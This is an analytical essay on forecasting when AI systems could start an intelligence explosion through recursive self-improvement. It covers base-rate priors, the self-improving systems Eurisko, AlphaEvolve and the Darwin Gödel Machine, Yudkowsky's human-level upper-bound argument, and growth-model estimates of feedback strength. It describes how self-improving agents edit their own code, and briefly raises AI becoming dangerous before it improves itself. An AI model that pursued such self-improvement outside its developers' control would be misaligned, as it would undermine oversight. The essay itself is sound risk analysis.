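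The probabilities in the lower rows are higher because Davidson expected labour and compute to grow quickly, so those 16 years contain many trials. He combines the definitions, gives an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible, and estimates 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

The formula also applies to the threshold, but these percentages don't, because AI might reach it before or after AGI. After 20 crossings without recursive self-improvement, a forecaster who gave the first one a chance of 1/10 should give the next one 3.3%, and the next 20 together 41%. A forecaster who began at 1/100 should give 0.8% and 14%.

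The failures account for little of the second forecaster's doubt. Twenty of them lower the chance per crossing only from 1/100 to 1/120, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/22. A sceptic who gives the next 20 crossings a 1% chance in total must have started by giving the first crossing a chance of about 1 in 2,000. Similarly, in Davidson's framework for AGI, a forecast below about 5% by 2036 comes mainly from having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

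### How much is each failure worth?

Laplace's rule assumes that every crossing has the same chance of reaching the threshold. But crossings build on one another, and some are far larger than others. If the threshold is a fixed level, a system that only slightly exceeds its predecessor has little chance of reaching it, and the chance grows with the size of the improvement.

Davidson argues that his method doesn't need the trials to be independent, because a forecaster can read it as a distribution over the total effort that success requires. Read this way, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that success comes on the first trial, 1/6 on the second and 1/12 on the third, with a very long tail. The arithmetic is the same, but the forecaster has to defend the shape of the distribution, as with any other prior over the threshold's location.

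Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, their estimates are within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because the number of steps remaining is unknown and may be only one.

A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's model, objects that AI research never had a clear "first trial" to which anyone could sensibly assign a probability. The same is true of the first frontier crossing. Reading the model as a distribution over total effort answers part of this objection, but the forecaster must still decide where to start counting.

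Many early systems were probably too weak for their failure to be informative. Yudkowsky describes a scenario in which AI can't usefully improve AI until it is good enough to do computer science, much as mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. In that case, earlier systems could not have started an intelligence explosion, and their failure to do so is not evidence about systems that can do computer science.

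Leaving out uninformative failures raises the forecast. If only three of the 20 crossings were real tests, Laplace's rule gives the next real test a 20% chance of success instead of 4.5%. For a forecaster who began at 1/100, the forecast rises only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Davidson finds a similar effect for AGI when he starts counting in 2000 instead of 1956. With the high first-trial probability, his estimate rises from 9% to 12% for calendar years and from 22% to 28% for compute. But if the mouse scenario is right, the next few systems may not be real tests either. That scenario makes an explosion less likely when systems are well below human-level skill and more likely when they are near it.

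Davidson's method also ignores how close current systems are to AGI, though he acknowledges that some people consider this the most important evidence. He thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. It can also make them too low, because each further year without AGI lowers the annual chance by about 0.3% of its value on his central setting, whether AI stood still that year or improved enormously.

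The past may also look safer than it was, because observers exist only where no disaster has killed them. Suppose the risk of explosion is either 10% at every crossing or 0.1% at every crossing, and a forecaster considers the two equally likely. Twenty crossings without an explosion would normally cut the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 11%, and the estimated risk of the next crossing from about 5% to 1.2%. But if every explosion kills everyone, any surviving observer will see a record without explosions, whichever risk is the true one. On this view the record is not evidence for either, and the estimated risk of the next crossing stays at about 5%.

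Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence of low risk, but this problem arises only for intelligence explosions that would leave no witnesses. People would have survived and noticed a self-improvement loop that accelerated slowly or ran out before becoming dangerous, so the absence of such cases is evidence that earlier systems were below the threshold.

Observer selection also affects estimates of how much search evolution needed to produce intelligence. Intelligent beings always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it failed on nearly all others. Yudkowsky notes that this search could therefore be almost arbitrarily larger than 10⁴⁰ organisms, although he finds that such arguments are little help in working out the details of an intelligence explosion.

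A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* uses observer selection to argue that AGI is near. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of them will live within the last doubling, so a random member of the group should expect AGI about one doubling away. This argument relies on treating oneself as a random draw from a group with vague boundaries. It would also have been wrong if someone had made it several doublings ago.

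### Programs that improve themselves

Self-improving programs are a more direct test than compilers or evolution, because their designers tried to achieve recursive self-improvement. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working program that met his strict definition of it.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat made an early attempt. His 1976 program AM explored mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb about which ideas to pursue. AM seemed to promise super-intelligent machines, but Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observes that no generation of automated mathematicians followed. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, attributes AM's failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics. AM opened up new fields of mathematics but had no good rules for exploring them. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, recall that making heuristics one more field for AM to explore had seemed straightforward.

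Lenat built Eurisko to improve itself, with heuristics that could modify other heuristics. In 1981 it won a national tournament of the space-battle game Traveller with a fleet of its own design, though the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* says it had "some help from its inventor". Eurisko also had some success in chip design.

These results show that Eurisko could find good designs, but not whether it was getting better at finding heuristics. According to LessWrong's entry on the program, the code was not released until after Lenat's death in 2023, so outsiders had little chance to separate the program's contribution from his.

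AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, has produced gains that are easier to measure. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on Volker Strassen's method in 56 years. Strassen's method needs 49, so the saving is 2%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of the 54 matrix sizes tested and improved on it for 14.

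AlphaEvolve has also improved the infrastructure behind its own language model, Gemini. It made one piece of code used in training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by 1%. The code therefore took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would shorten the run by about 5%. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule, which recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

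The loop would sustain itself only if a 1% saving in Gemini's training time led AlphaEvolve to find further savings of at least 1%, but slightly faster training lets AlphaEvolve search only slightly more. Each round also takes months, because AlphaEvolve benefits only through the next version of Gemini.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. It found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. It also cut the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%, and the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the company's own claims. They show AlphaEvolve spreading to more tasks, which matters because a loop that improves many components is less likely to run out of improvements, but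 they don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

AlphaEvolve has stayed narrow mainly because it needs an automatic score. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a task that suits it well. AlphaEvolve rewrites an optimisation program, which runs for about five hours on one graphics processor and produces a single number to minimise. Much of AI research has no such number, including choosing which question to study and judging whether a small experiment's result will hold in a much larger model.

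The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to a closed loop because it edits its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. The agent examines its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. Versions that can still edit code go into an archive, and any of them may become the parent of the next version.

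After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software repositories, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had learned to make several attempts and pick the best. The gains carried over to a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With that model, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved agent solved 59.5%.

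Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which only the original agent, never an improved one, made the changes. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the better agents were also better at improving agents, which is the feedback that recursive self-improvement requires. It doesn't show that the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself. Test scores are also a poor way to detect runaway growth, because they can't rise above 100%.

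The experiment had other limits. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the resulting agent performed worse than the best proprietary systems. Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. The agents also couldn't change the language model they ran on or the procedure that chose which of them to modify.

Researchers have since loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

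Zhang and colleagues left retraining the language model to future work because of its cost. This restriction matters most for the forecast, because the model's ability limits what the surrounding software can do. If an agent could retrain its own model and pass the improvement to its successors, the failures of agents with frozen models would be weak evidence about whether it would take off.

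## Why is human-level computer science treated as an upper bound?

The record of past systems gives forecasters a lower bound for the threshold but doesn't show how far above that bound it could lie. They base an upper bound on the abilities of the people who improve AI now. An AI that matched the best of them at computer science could do the same work faster and in many copies, so if self-improvement can ever sustain itself, it should be able to at that level.

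### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky gave the argument its standard form. He imagines an AI equivalent of John von Neumann that explores computer science "to greater serial depth and parallel width than previous AI designers ever managed". Serial depth is the length of a chain of work in which each step depends on the one before, and an AI that thinks faster can follow longer chains. Parallel width is the number of lines of work under way at once, and more copies of the AI can pursue more of them. Yudkowsky calls this AI the "fast parallel von Neumann". The argument about it has four steps:

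1. People improve AI by doing computer science.
2. The fast parallel von Neumann does computer science as well as the best people, and does more of it than all earlier AI designers put together.
3. If this AI can't build anything better than itself, people can't either, because their effort is smaller and no more skilled.
4. AI would then stop improving at about this level, and no explosion would follow. So if an explosion is possible at all, this AI should be able to start one.

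The first step is true only if "computer science" covers everything AI researchers do, including choosing questions, designing experiments and guessing which results from small experiments will hold up in a large model. An AI that only writes excellent code to order would not qualify. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) trace AI progress to better software and more computing power. Computer scientists produce the software, but much of the extra computing power comes from chip engineers and larger budgets, so the argument is strongest for improvements in software.

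J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that if people can build an AI that is their equal, that AI can presumably build another at the same level, but this doesn't mean that either could keep improving without limit. The AI overtakes its makers only because it is faster and more numerous.

The third step assumes that a smaller effort can't succeed where a larger, equally skilled one has failed. An exception would be an insight that people have and the AI lacks, but an AI without that insight would not yet match the best people at computer science.

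The last step has a gap, because a system that can build one better successor might still be unable to sustain the loop. Suppose the fast parallel von Neumann is at 100 on some scale. With a fixed stock of chips, each of its improvements might be smaller than the last, so that it levels off at 110. Its developers could then buy more chips and reach 130, where the loop sustains itself. An explosion is possible in this case, but the threshold is above the supposed upper bound. Yudkowsky calls the bound "pragmatic", which is about right, and a forecaster should keep some probability for thresholds above it.

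He also limits the argument to the case where an explosion "can happen at all", a condition that people who cite the bound sometimes omit. The argument gives no reason to think his fizzle scenario is unlikely. A forecaster who gives that scenario a 20% chance can put at most 80% on the threshold being at or below the human level, however convincing the four steps are.

### Skills the AI can do without

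None of the four steps requires skills outside AI research, such as persuading people. AI may therefore reach the threshold before it matches people in general, and a forecaster who waits for general human-level AI could notice too late. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre in Oxford, similarly describes automating research and development as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, whereas in earlier accounts of the risk AGI agents drove it.

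Eth and Davidson define a similar milestone as AI systems that can fully automate AI research and development, meaning they could replace any remote worker at the companies building the most advanced AI. This is less than AGI but still a demanding standard, because a system that fails at one essential research job doesn't meet it. Unlike Yudkowsky, they don't include great speed or large numbers of systems in the definition, but argue that both would follow from the way developers make AI.

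Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that in 2025, a developer with enough chips to train a leading model could afterwards use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. This number grows with the developer's computing power. Language models are usually trained so that a developer with 100 times the computing power makes the model 10 times larger and trains it on 10 times as much data. Each copy then needs 10 times as much computing power to run, so the training chips can run 10 times as many copies as before. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

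By comparison, Eth and Davidson put the number of people working on AI software worldwide at perhaps hundreds of thousands, most of whom are not trying to advance the best systems. The copies could also work around the clock, return to saved versions of themselves, and split up to carry out a plan that one of them had made. If each copy matched a top researcher, their combined effort would far exceed any past human effort, as the second step of the argument requires. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months. As a rough estimate, they suggest that with the copies doing research, it might double every month or two.

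Eth and Davidson add that the first AI to match researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million copies would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. The AI's work would be good enough for the argument, but there would be too little of it, so its arrival would not guarantee that AI had crossed the threshold, even if one exists. If efficiency doubled every six months, removing a thousandfold handicap would take about five years. Eth and Davidson think it would take only a few months to a few years, because AI would already be speeding up the work.

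### How far below the bound?

Yudkowsky expects the threshold to lie below the upper bound. He reasons that true values are unlikely to fall exactly on a bound, so an intelligence explosion would probably start well before anyone built an AI equivalent to a fast, parallel von Neumann.

This reasoning works when the bound has nothing to do with what determines the value. If a stranger walks through a two-metre doorway without stooping, two metres is an upper bound on the stranger's height, but nobody would guess that the stranger is exactly two metres tall. By contrast, if an exam ends at noon, noon is an upper bound on when a pupil hands in the paper, and many pupils hand it in exactly then because the deadline makes them stop.

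The threshold could be at the upper bound or very close to it. If AI below human level is as poor at improving AI as Yudkowsky's mice are at modifying mice, people have to make all the important improvements until AI can do competitive computer science.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) dates the explosion from the moment a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. An AI that met only the minimum standard for general intelligence, such as a household robot that can do any chore, might be unable to work there. Until an AI can, he argues, progress continues as usual, because it can go no faster than people can think. His starting point is partly a matter of definition, since he deliberately excludes the build-up before it. But the claim that human thinking limits the speed of progress is substantive, and it gives a reason to expect the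 threshold near human level.

A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously can spread some of the probability evenly over the scale and put the rest at the human level. Suppose AI is at 0, the best human computer scientists are at 100, and the threshold lies somewhere between. If all levels are equally likely, the median is 50. If the forecaster instead puts 40% of the probability at 100 and spreads the other 60% evenly, the cumulative probability reaches 50% at 50/60 of the way up the scale, so the median rises to about 83.

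| Probability placed at 100 | Median | Chance that the threshold is in the next 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10% |
| 20% | 62.5 | 8% |
| 40% | 83 | 6% |
| 60% | 100 | 4% |

The lump of probability at the human level moves the median much more than it changes the chance of a near threshold. With a lump of 40%, the median rises by 33 points, but the chance that AI will cross the threshold in the next ten points only falls from 10% to 6%. The last column matters more than the median to someone worried about being caught unprepared.

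The disagreement grows as AI improves. If AI reaches 50 without crossing the threshold, the forecaster without a lump puts a 20% chance on crossing it in the next ten points. The forecaster who started with a 40% lump puts that chance at 8.6% and now has 57% at the human level. At 90, the lump has grown to 87%. As AI improves without crossing the threshold, this forecaster grows more confident that it won't cross until it matches people, which is correct if the deadline picture is right but dangerous otherwise.

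A spike at exactly 100 is hard to defend, because research consists of many tasks and AI takes them over gradually. Suppose AI does some share of the work in almost no time, and people concentrate on the rest. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast when it does 90%, and a hundred times as fast when it does 99%. People remain the bottleneck almost to the end, but most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. The forecaster could therefore spread the 40% over the range from 90 to 100. The median stays at 83, so how the probability is spread within that range matters less than how much is placed there.

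The size depends on how much AI contributes while it is still worse than researchers. In the extreme scenario, it contributes nothing. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are evidence against this, since both improved AI systems without being able to do a researcher's whole job. But their gains were small or confined to the software around a frozen model, so they are compatible with a milder scenario in which AI contributes something early and becomes decisive only near human level. The milder scenario still deserves substantial probability, and 40% is not an extreme figure for it.

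Developers could also create a lump deliberately. Yudkowsky notes that a cautious project might forbid its AI to modify itself until it understood its own design well enough to prove that a change was safe. Proving this would require more skill in computer science than self-improvement does, so the project's AI would begin to improve itself later than a rival's. For projects without this restriction, he estimates that the threshold lies significantly below the fast parallel von Neumann.

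### Hall's community of scientists

Hall concludes that AIs must reach the level of research scientists, and that "there must be a community of them", before self-improvement has scope for unlimited feedback. He infers that any takeoff will be slower than people might have imagined.

About 1% of people become scientists or engineers, and part of his reasoning is that the average human mind may not be quite good enough to keep learning without limit. Running such a mind faster might only get a lot of ordinary work done. This agrees with the upper-bound argument, which also starts from the best researchers.

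The argument also requires a community, because a single mind might become so set in its ways that it never escapes a mistaken approach, even with unlimited time and memory. Hall observes that major advances often come from someone who works against their field's orthodoxy, as Alfred Wegener did with continental drift. In a community, people start with different biases, and eventually someone's bias happens to fit the problem.

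Hall supplies much of the reply himself earlier in the same article, where he writes that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. He also calculates that ten years after the first human-level AI, computers of the same cost would run it 1,000 times as fast, so it could produce a person's lifetime output in a couple of weeks. The 1,000-fold speedup assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the rate Eth and Davidson cite, hardware alone gives a 32-fold speedup in ten years, and software improvements would add to this.

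Hall differs from later authors mainly in how much hardware he thought each copy would need. In 2007 he estimated that one of the world's ten or so fastest supercomputers, running full time, would only approximate one normal human mind. A community would have needed hundreds of such machines, so it was reasonable to expect a long delay between the first artificial scientist and the first community. Training a language model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the same chips can then run a vast number of copies. On Eth and Davidson's figures, the community could arrive almost as soon as its first member, unless each copy has to think for a very long time.

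Copying doesn't fully answer the worry about biases, however. A million copies of one model may share the same blind spots, which would make them more like one very productive scientist than a community. Developers can give the copies different instructions or train them on different data, and people could still propose ideas of their own. It is unclear how much variety this would produce, so Hall's objection still has some force on this point.

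Other critics also compare AI with the whole of humanity. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, cites the physicist David Deutsch, who sees no reason to single out AI when the world already has billions of human minds. The collection's reply is that digital minds would be faster, easier to copy and better able to coordinate their goals. This is a fair answer for AI research, since only a small fraction of people work on it.

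*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the economist Robin Hanson's criticism of a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and then find a big innovation. Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson, without claiming that Hanson endorses it, the broader view that no single AI would contribute more than a small part of the world's progress in computer science. Even if that is right, a large population of AIs could reach the threshold together. Hanson's criticism bears more on who would control an explosion than on the capability level at which one could start.

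*How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, which disputes many of Hall's points, reports his 2008 argument that an AI would have to earn its living and could spend only a small proportion of its resources on self-improvement. Developers do have to divide their chips between research and paying customers. But if there were ten million copies of an AI, a tenth of them would be a million, which could still far exceed the human research effort. Hall's objection is stronger if each copy needs a lot of computing power, because research and customers would then compete for far fewer copies.

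Hall's view therefore changes the amount of work required at the upper bound more than the level of skill. More carefully stated, the bound is AI that matches the best researchers and is cheap enough to run as a varied community of them. Yudkowsky's phrase "fast parallel von Neumann" covers speed and numbers but not variety.

### The order in which tasks reach human level

AI matches people at some tasks long before others. Chess programs beat the world champion decades before any program could write a decent essay. Even if forecasters accept the upper bound, they still need to know whether AI will match people at AI research earlier or later than at most other tasks.

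Hall expected human-level computer science to come late. He wrote that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of AI. Programming has instead turned out to be one of the earlier jobs that AI helps with. By 2025, several AI researchers had told Eth and Davidson that GitHub Copilot, a program that completes code as people type, roughly doubled their programming productivity. But programming is only one part of AI research, and early success at it doesn't mean the rest will follow quickly.

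Soares and Bensinger's 2022 post *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* describes another way self-improvement could come late. They think people might "fumble their way" to an AI that is very powerful before it does much to improve itself. If its design is large and messy, it might master advanced nanotechnology before it understands its own workings. AI could then become dangerous while still below the threshold, so the upper bound on the threshold is not an upper bound on the capability at which AI can do serious harm.

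One commenter on the post argues that making AI better is one of the many things people do, so without special reasons to expect otherwise, AI should overtake people at it at roughly the same time as at other things, neither first nor last. The commenter guesses that AI will be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it is superhuman at AI research, and describes this range as a made-up 50% interval.

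The same upper bound on research skill gives very different forecasts on an index of general capability, depending on where AI research falls on that index. Suppose the index gives the percentage of tasks at which AI matches people, AI now scores near 0, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere below the score at which AI can do AI research. If AI can't do AI research until it scores 100, the threshold has a 10% chance of falling within the next ten points. The chance is 17% if AI can do AI research at 60, and 67% if it can do so at 15.

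If AI research falls in the middle of the order, the commenter expects that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, similar systems will be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields, with a median guess of about a trillion. People would then have plenty of notice that AI was becoming powerful. They might have little if AI research came much earlier in the order, because AI could be improving itself rapidly while most other work still depended on people.

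There are reasons to doubt that the order is random. Developers want AI that speeds up their own research, so they will probably direct effort towards it. Code is also easier to test than most kinds of work, which makes it easier to train AI to write code well. But tasks such as choosing a promising question have no quick test, and AI may master them much later. AI reaches the upper bound only when it matches people at all of these tasks, including the hardest. The threshold itself might require only some of them, so AI could cross it while people are still better at choosing what to study.

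## Could AI reach the human level without progress taking off?

Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee that progress will accelerate, because ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. Human-level computer science is therefore an upper bound on the threshold only if AI researchers multiply faster than their problems get harder. Growth models express this condition as a number that people can try to estimate.

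### The basic model

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far, for example in researcher-years. The model makes two assumptions:

- Software grows as a power of cumulative effort, S = R^r. When cumulative effort doubles, software doubles r times. The exponent r is the feedback strength.
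- AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Effort per month is then proportional to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers now supply that effort, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.71 for r = 2, 1 for r = 1, and 2 for r = 0.5.

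Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. With r = 2, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 40 months. With r = 1, ten doublings take ten years, and with r = 0.5 they take more than a thousand years.

The threshold at r = 1 is the same as k = 1 in the reactor analogy. If research effort rises by 1% and stays there, software eventually becomes r% more efficient, which raises effort by another r%, and so on.

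Advances get harder to find in every version of this model. With r = 2, each doubling of software takes 41% more research effort than the last but still arrives sooner. Cunningham and colleagues point to industries from farming to semiconductors where steady growth has required ever more research, but this alone doesn't show that AI progress would slow down. A sceptic has to show that the effort needed more than doubles each time software doubles.

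Progress can also be very fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson suggested that software might double every month or two once AI does the research. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, but software still becomes a thousand times as efficient in just over two years. AI would have reached the human level and far surpassed it without ever reaching the threshold.

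### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient to run each year, while research staff at the leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

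He compares this with earlier results. Eth and Davidson estimated a range of 1 to 4 from several areas of software and concluded that the feedback would probably overcome diminishing returns. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) both computer vision and language models. The last column shows how long ten doublings would take in the basic model if the first took a year.

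| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 years |

Three of the four ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both acceleration and fizzling. Language models are the closest match to today's systems, and their range lies just above 1. This favours acceleration, but it is one estimate from a short, noisy record.

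Much of the uncertainty in r comes from its numerator, efficiency growth. Tadepalli pools four measures of it. The highest is based on how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Combined with his figure for staff growth, that measure alone would give an r of about 1.4, while the lowest would give 0.1.

The lowest measure comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without certain innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of 2.6 from improvements that help equally at any size. If they are right, much of what people count as software progress also needed more chips, but the basic model holds the stock of chips fixed.

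### Can extra researchers make up for scarce chips?

AIs that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. If the number of experiments can't grow, a thousand times as many researchers might achieve little more than the present staff.

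Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Below 1, adding one input alone raises output only up to a ceiling. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Suppose that labour makes up a third of research costs, close to one published estimate, and that research labour then rises a thousandfold with the same compute for experiments. The standard production function with a constant elasticity gives these results:

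| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 126-fold |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure this elasticity, using changes in the relative price of research labour and compute. Their estimates run from fixed proportions to easy substitution, which is the table's whole range. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

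The case against a bottleneck doesn't require a high elasticity. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. If doubling software efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, labour and experiments grow together, and the basic model still holds even with an elasticity of zero.

The dispute is about how large a useful experiment has to be. Researchers who can learn what they need from small models benefit from every gain in efficiency. If they have to test an idea at the full size of the latest model, the number of chips limits how many trials they can run, however clever they are. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises as training runs grow. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest runs would stop growing, so this pressure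 might ease during the period the model describes.

The finding by Gundlach and colleagues raises a similar question about training. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useless until developers have enough compute to exploit them, so a software loop on fixed chips would stall. But they also suggest that developers may have found improvements for large training runs because they were planning large runs, and that with a fixed stock of chips they would look for improvements that suit smaller ones, as university laboratories already do. It is unknown whether there are enough of these improvements to find.

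Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help, in which AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what the teams achieve. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More researchers or better ones

The basic model adds up research labour regardless of who does it. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

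If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster but still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce has to cover more tasks and does less work on each. In the long run, the slower of the two kinds of improvement limits overall progress, so progress accelerates only if the returns on efficiency and capability are both above 1. The return on efficiency is the usual r.

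Tadepalli estimates the return on capability using measurements from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to compute. He calculates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He estimates a return of 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency, although its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

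He then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. The returns to capability and efficiency both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, only the return to capability did in 37%, only the return to efficiency did in 7%, and neither did in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

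In this model, progress can accelerate even though people always keep some share of the tasks, provided that share shrinks fast enough. This supports placing much of the probability for the threshold below the human level. But Tadepalli leaves out experiments' need for compute, and that need could make acceleration harder. He also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only a gain in efficiency, which could make acceleration look harder than it is.

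A METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports the worry about quantity. METR had AI agents look for ways to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but after a few thousand dollars of computing per run they found almost nothing more, while the returns from people's work declined much less. More copies of the same agent would presumably have stopped finding improvements at the same point. However, the agents' results come from a single run on one narrow task, and a better agent might keep finding improvements for much longer.

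### How strong is the loop now?

AI does only part of the research today, so r alone overstates the strength of the present loop. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that strength by multiplying three responses: how much software improves with research effort, how much AI capability improves with better software, and how much research effort rises with more capable AI. The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

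The first response, r, is estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8.

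Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". In the reactor analogy, their figures imply a k of about 0.56.

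This conclusion depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models, each point would have to add only 8%, so the 9% would be enough. With the 0.83 from chess, each point would have to add 19%. The 9% is an average over the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

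They also model a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips. Adding this loop could push the total above 1 even if the software loop is below 1 on its own. AI progress would then speed up, but this wouldn't count as crossing the threshold, which is defined with compute held fixed.

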